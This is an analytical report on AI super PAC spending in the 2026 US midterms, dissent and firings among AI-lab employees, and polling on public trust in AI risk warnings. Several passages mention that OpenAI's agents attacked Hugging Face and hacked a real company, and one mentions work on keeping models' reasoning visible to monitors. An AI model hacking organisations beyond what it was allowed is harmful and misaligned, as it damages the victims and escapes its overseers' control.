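Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage sets out how each network did.

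Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. Estimates of its spending there range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the network's victories came in safe seats.

The Democrats that Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. One of the Democrats was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now be able to write federal bills. Another, Manny Rutinel, unseated a Republican congressman in Colorado after Public First spent $600,000 against the incumbent. Among the Republicans, Rhett Marques won his primary in Alabama after Public First spent $960,000 to help him, then lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour his party.

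All eleven general election candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, lost. That total counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. The record is less impressive because nine of the ten people defeated were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles. His defeat is more interesting because the national swing can't explain it, although many local factors could have decided a single race.

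Win rates are a bad measure of political spending because a super PAC can raise its rate by spending $50,000 on a candidate who is sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, whose spokesman boasted of winning about 92% of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

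### Did AI change anyone's vote?

Public First's record is a useful comparison because the network supported candidates in both parties with the same general message. If its money or its position on AI had decided these races, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. Party predicted the results much better. The network might have chosen weaker Republicans, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap in a year when Republicans were losing across the country.

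In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two subjects, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone who fears that AI will escape human control would both have given that answer. People are also not very good at reporting why they voted as they did. For example, a Democrat who disliked data centres might have voted for the Democratic candidate anyway.

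Local ballots on data centres are much clearer evidence, because voters were deciding only that issue. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballots. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Candidates don't usually pay for messages that their pollsters think are ineffective. But a vote against a local data centre doesn't show support for testing frontier models, and the AI safety field would be unwise to assume that it does.

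Advertisements paid for with AI money often avoided the subject of AI regulation. Leading the Future's Republican arm funded one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China (Texas Tribune, 2026). It didn't include his views on AI regulation, so voters could not have judged those views from it.

Whatever voters meant, politicians seem to have taken the election as a warning, and that may do more for regulation than the result in any single race. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two days after the vote, Sean Spicer, President Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and could win it back by writing Trump's accord into law.

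### Did the money buy access or silence?

It is too early to say what Public First's donors will get, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. The winners would probably have listened to them anyway. Wiener was writing AI safety bills before Public First existed. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor and effective altruist who gave to both parties, told Curi that he chose candidates who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. A friendly meeting with a politician who already agreed with the donor is weak evidence that the donation had any effect.

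Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, is a more suggestive case. Shultz found only three federal donations in his name before 2026, all to Democrats or others on the left, starting with $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016. Shultz found no federal donations from Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, before April 2026, when she began giving the maximum to Republicans. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time. Brown reportedly helped repair the company's relations with the White House, and he attended the signing of Trump's accord in September.

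Shultz thinks this was a convenient change of party, and the timing supports him. But a maximum gift is $3,500 per candidate for each election, which is unlikely to impress a party that was getting hundreds of millions of dollars from Musk. Brown's willingness to appear in Washington as a friendly Republican probably mattered more, and the White House needed Anthropic's signature on the accord anyway.

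The opposite worry is that the spending made politicians avoid AI. Leicht wrote in the summer that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position on it, and that some candidates refused to discuss AI policy because races that attract AI money tend to become about AI. He named none of them. By autumn many Democrats were attacking data centres, so not all politicians were avoiding the subject, though a candidate can do that without saying what a frontier AI company should have to do.

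If candidates did go quiet, the effect of Public First's money depends on what frightened them. Eliosoff started giving because he thought Leading the Future would attack anyone who spoke up. If he is right, the money makes it safer to speak, since a candidate who is attacked can expect help. Leicht thinks the fight itself deters people, in which case more money for Public First's side makes the silence worse. The Bores race fits both views, because Bores received ample help but was also at the center of the fight for months.

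Taking AI money has itself become embarrassing. According to Common Dreams, the left-wing advocacy group Demand Progress set up a website that tracks which candidates Leading the Future has helped. Critics are also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) warns the party against letting companies that want to shape the rules fund politics and safety projects. Some Democrats make the more practical complaint that Guardrails Alliance's attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less likely to regulate AI.

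### What should newly rich employees do with their money?

Much more money may enter elections if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, as both plan to. Shultz estimates Tom Brown's fortune at $15.5 billion, and about half of one per cent of that would have paid for all AI super PAC spending on the 2026 congressional races.

Leicht, who complained about the safety groups' campaign against the Great American AI Act, fears that this wealth will do harm if it goes through the few organisations that are ready to spend it. Opponents can easily describe a handful of similar groups, which makes it easy to raise money against them. If Public First supports a candidate, Leading the Future has a reason to attack that candidate, to keep an opponent out of Congress and to deny its rival a success. Leicht adds that the attacker doesn't need to match the other side's spending, since a smaller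 sum can cancel out a larger one if it draws enough attention.

This is another reason Leicht wants more organisations with different politics. A conservative interested in AI safety may refuse to meet a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist may refuse to meet anyone connected to an AI company, but each might listen to a group closer to their own politics. Officials who are clearly not effective altruists, such as Emil Michael, now work on AI security, so Leicht expects attacks on the field as a strange sect to lose force unless the field keeps its own coalition small. New groups need time to hire experienced people and earn trust, and he advises employees to announce what they would fund before they have the money.

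There is a serious case for concentrating the money in one large fund instead. Leading the Future's threats work only if candidates expect to face them alone, and a large fund can make a more convincing promise to defend its allies than a dozen small ones can. Campaign professionals told donors that fighting for Bores, however expensive, was better than letting Leading the Future gain a reputation like Fairshake's for destroying people. Those who favour concentration also expect Democrats to lead on regulation, and think no Democrat can get far without unions and child safety groups. They therefore think the field should join that alliance and fund it properly.

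Leicht replies that more money achieves little once both sides of a race are well funded. He would rather spend it earlier, on finding arguments for AI safety that suit each kind of politician. The Bores race supports his first point, because Bores, whom Leicht considers charismatic, lost even though more than $18 million was spent to elect him. The race doesn't show that a smaller sum can cancel out a larger one, since Lasher might have won without Leading the Future's help.

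The November results strengthened the case for an alliance with Democrats, who will control both houses. But the field still needs Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican president can veto them. Public First tried to elect Republicans and mostly failed. A separate conservative group might have chosen better candidates or found a better message for them, but it might also have lost just as badly in a year that favored Democrats.

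Leicht's plan has a problem that adding more organisations can't solve. If ten groups with different messages all depend on money from Anthropic shares, a hostile journalist could easily use public filings to present them as one network, and would be partly right. The groups would be more convincing if some of their money came from people with no stake in an AI company. Guardrails Alliance has started to do this by raising money from teachers' unions as well as technology workers.

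## Company employees who speak out, 2024 to 2026

Some of the technology workers who gave to Guardrails Alliance worked at OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. They were spending their own money against their boss, so their donations are hard to explain as something they did for the company.

An employee of an AI company has seen things that outsiders haven't, such as how unreleased models behave in tests. A warning is also more believable if the speaker could lose a job or shares by giving it. But the job also gives people reasons to keep quiet. Someone whose shares are worth millions may find it easy to believe that the company is being careful. Confidentiality rules often let employees say that they are worried but not why, and most people are loyal to colleagues they like. A listener therefore needs to know whether the speaker stands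 to gain or lose by speaking. An Anthropic engineer risks little by saying that AI is dangerous, because the chief executive says so too, but risks more by saying that the company's own safety work is inadequate.

### What changed after 2024

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised, let people keep their shares and released nearly all its former employees from the agreements.

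The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to permit criticism, to set up an anonymous channel for reporting risks, and not to punish anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

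Criticising an AI company from inside has since become much more common. California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers, and leading researchers are in a stronger position. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that companies competing for the best researchers have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable terms for receiving their shares, and considerable freedom to argue about AI on X. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep such people.

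### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the money still hadn't arrived by the end of June.

By spring, many OpenAI employees were unhappy with the super PAC, which some saw as their leaders' attempt to block AI regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that at a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, to clarify OpenAI's connection to it. On June 1 the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that OpenAI had never given money to a super PAC, that Brockman had acted in a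 personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and Anna had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times first made the message public on September 30. Brockman had made the reversal by June, although the later report made it look like a September decision.

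*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with making OpenAI's president back down. So does Guardrails Alliance, though it also mentions pressure from outside OpenAI and has an interest in claiming a victory. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) gives more weight to public anger about AI and data centres. It also mentions the Hugging Face attack and an open letter in which about a hundred Democratic campaign workers asked their party to refuse the super PAC's money.

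OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July and the campaign workers wrote in September, so neither can explain Brockman's June message, although both may have discouraged him from changing his mind again. The staff complaints came at the right time, and in the message he gave the effect on employees as a reason for regret. But he was writing to employees, so he would naturally have mentioned them. The payment was also overdue before the May meeting, so he may already have had doubts. He said publicly that month that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending. Staff pressure was probably a large part of the explanation, but unlikely to have been all of it.

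The reversal did not leave Leading the Future short of money, because it also had $50 million from its venture capitalist donors.

Staff may have had more effect on OpenAI's own lobbying. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. According to Transformer, it dropped that support within weeks of employees saying they were disappointed, and endorsed the state's much stronger SB 315 instead. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company towards working with legislators. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Other people close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

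### Where OpenAI's staff sent their money

Seven OpenAI employees gave Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave to the other side. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups supporting him, while Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat him. At Anthropic, workers gave to the same side as their chief executive.

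The OpenAI gifts are stronger evidence of sincerity, because the donors had nothing to gain at work by annoying the company's president. Anthropic's staff may be just as sincere, since many presumably chose the company because they agreed with it, but their donations can't show this. Neither set of records shows what a typical employee thinks, because seven people are a tiny part of a company with about 10,000 staff, and people who make large political gifts are unusual anywhere.

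### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

A much larger group of employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, about a week after the Hugging Face disclosure. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They said no company or country could easily slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for everyone to slow down together.

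The petition included no request for an immediate slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

On the first day, a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied a list of 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. That makes about 24% anonymous, compared with 46% of those who signed the much bolder letter in 2024. The number soon passed 1,300. An early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

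| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind's staff | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but senior people were much more likely to sign. Senior signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Dean Ball, who had led the detailed case against SB 1047's backers in 2024, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said it would be negligent not to plan how to slow AI development in case that became necessary.

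OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed it therefore took much less risk than the people who wrote the 2024 letter. Encode was one of the nonprofits that supported the petition, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode a year earlier.

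Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, complained that the petition was "softpedaling". It opened by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this was not guaranteed. Soares found this a strange way to describe a technology when experts disagree about whether its chance of destroying civilisation is nearer 2% or 90%. Engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague, but thought this was deliberate and right, because many of the most important signatories would not have signed a blunter text.

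The petition got attention in Washington. Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. On August 4 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He cited the warnings of "the people building them", so the signatories' jobs clearly mattered to him. But he gave as much space to recent incidents in which AI models had hacked real organisations, and he wanted mandatory rules, which the petition hadn't requested. But when Amodei proposed an actual slowdown in September, President Trump called the idea a hoax.

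### Resignations before and after Hugging Face

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week in February 2026, warning of AI's risks. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 that year got far more attention. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The post had more than 100 million views in a day, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete.

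Coxon also attacked Anthropic's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. Their support is in some ways more impressive than his resignation, because they still had to face their managers afterward.

David Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). This seems unlikely, although Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after the resignation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it would have been odd to arrange for a former employee to tell millions of people that its safety work was poor. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Coxon's post made it harder for Amodei to say nothing. Even this may overstate the post's influence, since Lehane said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already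 been working together on safety for several weeks.

In both February and September, people who had worked on AI at leading companies gave up their jobs to warn the public, so employment doesn't easily explain why the warnings came across differently. Between those months, OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, and a warning that had sounded speculative began to sound like an explanation of the news.

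### The limits of dissent

On October 1 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

The three gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said he had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing at the time. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning visible to human monitors. He said that senior people supported this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked IT to remove the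 access but IT had not, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's research to The Information, a technology publication.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. An outsider can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and it probably needs stricter rules about information if it lets evaluators into its offices. The dismissals also don't show that OpenAI punishes opinions, since it had endorsed a petition that 394 of its employees signed, by the three researchers' count.

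But safety researchers often can't do their jobs without talking to outsiders, and if they don't know what they may share, the careful ones will share less. Korbak and colleagues feared this, and also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict METR's access. They asked the company to write down clear rules for working with outside groups. The 2024 letter had called for protection for people who reveal confidential information as a last resort. This remains the hardest thing for a company to grant, much harder than a promise to tolerate criticism.

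Staff activism has also annoyed some officials. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies kept opposing proposals and then supporting them. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy". Researchers at Anthropic had similarly complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Officials who negotiate with a chief executive want the company to keep the agreement, and they can be less certain that it will if its researchers can overturn it.

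This complaint is easy to exaggerate. A White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner, and the company had signed the president's accord two days before the dismissals. People who preferred the old OpenAI, which usually opposed regulation, may also describe a change they dislike as unreliability. Staff also don't always get what they want. Earlier in the year, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging resistance to the Pentagon's demands on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, but OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time.

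### Should worried people work at AI companies?

Even after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended working inside AI companies. They argued that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and then need outside experts to help address those risks. For example, Korbak helped METR investigate an incident it could not have examined without someone at OpenAI, and Wang says she coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular.

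Lovely argues in Obsolete that AI researchers have leverage because they are scarce, so executives need to avoid alienating them. He thinks OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face attack because its employees might have turned against it if it had hidden the truth.

But Lovely also makes one of the better arguments on the other side. He thinks that OpenAI's leaders want to stop regulation and have put "layers between the company and dirty tricks" so that employees won't feel responsible. After the June 1 statement, Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was pleased that staff could now show it to congressional aides. If aides believed him, his reputation for caring about safety would have helped OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future, a super PAC that its president had funded. Transformer then reported that Nathan Leamer, who ran the super PAC's sister organisation,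 had named OpenAI as one of his funders a month earlier. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied it.

Congressional aides seem to have been harder to persuade. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that the super PAC "is seen as the real voice of OpenAI" there, because the company's leaders paid for it. If that is right, the employees' good reputation did little to help OpenAI in Congress. Lovely thinks the reassurance mainly helped within the company, where it let people keep working with a clear conscience.

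Lending a company credibility is also harmful only if the company doesn't deserve it. If safety staff make a company's models much safer, the public should trust it more. However, outsiders can see that a company employs many well-known safety researchers, but not how often managers overrule them. A person deciding whether to take a safety job could ask what the team has stopped or delayed in the past year, and whether its members may say so in public.

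The argument from leverage also implies that someone who wants influence over an AI company may gain the most by doing the work they think is dangerous. Executives have most reason to please the researchers who make models more capable, because those are the people rivals most want to hire. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were safety specialists, and their expertise did not protect them.

Resigning is a partial way out of depending on the industry, and people have used it differently. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and went to Anthropic, where he signed the 2026 petition. Kokotajlo left the companies altogether and became one of their best-known critics. Yet when more than a thousand people who had stayed signed the petition, he raised his estimate of the chance that the world would handle advanced AI sensibly. Coxon's warning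 would have reached far fewer people if he had refused to join an AI company, but an employee can resign in protest only once, and most worried employees never do.

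## Whom the public believes about AI risk

Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience, but that doesn't show how many readers believed him. Public opinion matters to the AI safety field because voters could give it political power that doesn't depend on AI companies. Polls suggest most Americans worry about AI and distrust the people who build it. It is much less clear whether that distrust extends to safety advocates with ties to the industry.

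### Fear of AI and trust in its makers

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In the largest, Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the concerned had outnumbered the excited by about two to one. All five surveys used probability samples, which means pollsters chose people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew put the same question to a random sample.

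Many people are also worried about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk. That is fair, but because the question says "could potentially", someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might still be somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

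Concern that AI will end humanity has grown mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by mid-September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that people also think these companies have too much influence on lawmakers. Distrust extends beyond the United States. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% thought AI developers did not have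 the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

Government is not much more popular. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC from September 24 to 28, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, narrowly ahead of state governments and Congress. Perhaps some people dislike those who run the industry but think that only the industry understands AI well enough to oversee it.

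Scientists may not be a safer choice of messenger. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

Public opinion looks more encouraging for evaluators such as METR. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development. Pollsters have asked mostly about companies and politicians, so it is hard to know whether the public would accept METR as independent. Most people have probably never heard of it. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei. METR, a nonprofit that tests models from Amodei's company, is surely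 less well known than he is.

Many Americans share the fears of AI executives whom they don't trust. The two attitudes are compatible, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people you distrust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 American survey in which people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people who trusted the government more tended to favour them. If this pattern still holds, safety advocates can gain from public distrust of the industry as long as voters see them as its critics.

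### Did the attacks on effective altruism change public opinion?

Several pollsters were polling the public while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism in September 2026. Their main questions were about AI, so they could show at most an indirect effect of the attacks, such as people worrying less about AI after hearing that the worry came from a strange sect. Earlier polls for comparison include Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a March Quinnipiac poll, which The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported.

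| Poll | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 (Labow) | 64% say AI is developing too quickly | 63% in February (Pew Research Center) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30 | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% in March (The Star) |
| Navigator Research, October 1–5 | 46% favourable to AI, 45% unfavourable | 42% and 51% in September |

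Only Navigator found much movement. Among Republicans, AI's net favourability (the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one) rose from minus 1 in September to plus 15 in October. The attacks on effective altruism might have contributed, since Republicans were the most likely to listen to them. But President Trump had hosted the heads of the big AI companies two days before the October poll began, which could have reassured his supporters. Net favourability had also been plus 17 in December 2025, so Republicans may have returned to their usual opinion after a month of alarming news. Sampling error could also explain much of the rise, since it could easily move net favourability by 13 points if each poll included 400 Republicans.

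The larger change in opinion came before the attacks. The share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to The Star. News coverage has sometimes attributed public fear to the industry's own warnings. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a mid-September Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. But a single poll can't show why people hold a belief, and the Hugging Face attack, which had been in the news since July, could also have influenced the answers.

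General opinions about AI seem fairly stable over a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed Americans in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 people answered both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%. But opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. People can evidently change their minds quickly about a building near their home, but a memo about Dario Amodei's friends is much further removed from their daily lives.

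Public worry about AI did not collapse, but these polls can't show whether effective altruism or METR lost credibility. To measure that, a pollster would have needed to ask about them by name in August and again in October. The attacks may also have influenced officials and donors without reaching voters.

### Does the messenger matter?

An experiment can show better than a poll whether people care who gives a warning, because researchers can keep the warning the same and change the speaker. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes one that ran in China in April 2026. Each of 635 adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock post from Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a risk of AI. The post came from an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator, and described either a "visible" or an "invisible"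 risk, making twelve versions. Participants rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading it.

Zhang's data release describes the experiment's design but includes no results. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could detect a large difference between two sources, such as scientists and AI companies, but would probably miss a small one. The results might also not apply to America. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cites a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans.

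None of Zhang's six sources was a scientist funded by an AI company, the most relevant case here. Neither this experiment nor the two message tests described below examined whether disclosing industry funding changes what people believe.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show the same warning from the same scientist to two random groups of 1,000 people, and tell only one group that an investor in Anthropic pays the scientist's salary. A gap of more than about 4 percentage points in how many people believed the warning would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers should also test a reassuring message, because people who hear that a scientist has industry money might trust "this model is safe" less but "this model is dangerous" more, since the second seems to go against the funder's interests. The coin-jar experiment by Cain and colleagues is only a rough guide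 to the likely result, because paying an adviser to exaggerate the value of some coins creates a much simpler conflict of interest than METR's connections to Anthropic.

### Which warnings persuade people?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI people find compelling, rather than which speakers they believe. In October 2025 they showed 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk did only slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

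The paper explains this partly by people's tendency to avoid reminders of death and their reactions to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. For example, a parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a child but has never seen an AI take over the world.

The test is useful evidence about which message to choose, but it can't show how well any of them works, because one of the 18 would have come first even if none had moved people. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not measure whether anyone did. They also had a reason for caution about the winning theme, because people in focus groups who worried about losing their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the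 whole mental health theme. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the idea of an AI out of control may be less abstract now.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small surveys that the group calls "scrappy". About 570 Americans in total estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. Their average estimate before reading an argument was 24%, and the median was 11%.

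In the main survey of 500 people, 65% did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, claiming that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it about as compelling as the real ones, so some of the changes in estimates were probably noise. In a much smaller survey that printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Advocates who test their messages without counterarguments may overestimate their effect, since opponents will respond in a real campaign.

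The argument that experts are worried did worst, but this is a weak test of whether the public trusts experts, whose statements the field relies on. The argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, and a reader of the post suggested that this lowered the estimates of people who had started higher.

Both studies measured people's immediate reactions. To test whether a message had a lasting effect, researchers would need to interview the same people weeks later, after they had heard opposing messages. Votes are even harder to predict, since a voter can believe that AI is dangerous but care more about rent. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

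### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

David Sacks, while still President Trump's AI adviser, complained that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". A common explanation for the executives' warnings is that fear helps them sell AI.

Warnings about AI risk could help AI companies in several ways. An investor who hears that AI might overpower humanity may conclude that it will be extremely powerful, and so perhaps extremely profitable. If only a few careful companies can build it safely, those companies look like a good investment. Amodei has argued that developers who take safety seriously should build the most advanced AI before more reckless rivals do. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to Axios. Frightened officials may also ask the companies to help write the rules, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of this kind of regulatory capture. Steve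 Dowling, a former technology executive, called the warnings "part fundraising" and partly a way for companies to justify their existence.

The theory explains warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. If a chief executive predicts that AI will replace half of all office workers, an employer may take it as an advertisement. It is harder to sell software by warning that it could cause human extinction. Anthropic's very fast revenue growth also gave investors an ordinary reason to like the company.

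Public fear of AI can also hurt AI companies. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters that Axios cites, only 26% viewed AI positively, which made it less popular than ICE, the federal immigration police. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios they were worried about a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. Warnings are probably only part of the cause, since the sharpest recent change Annenberg found was in opposition to local data centres, not in general pessimism about AI. But a company that wanted only the benefits of fear could describe AI's power to investors in private and reassure everyone else. Publicly warning that AI might kill everyone would be a strange choice for such a company, unless its executives thought they could raise money now and deal with regulators later.

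Some executives may mean what they say, as Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios. People often have mixed motives, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each one matters.

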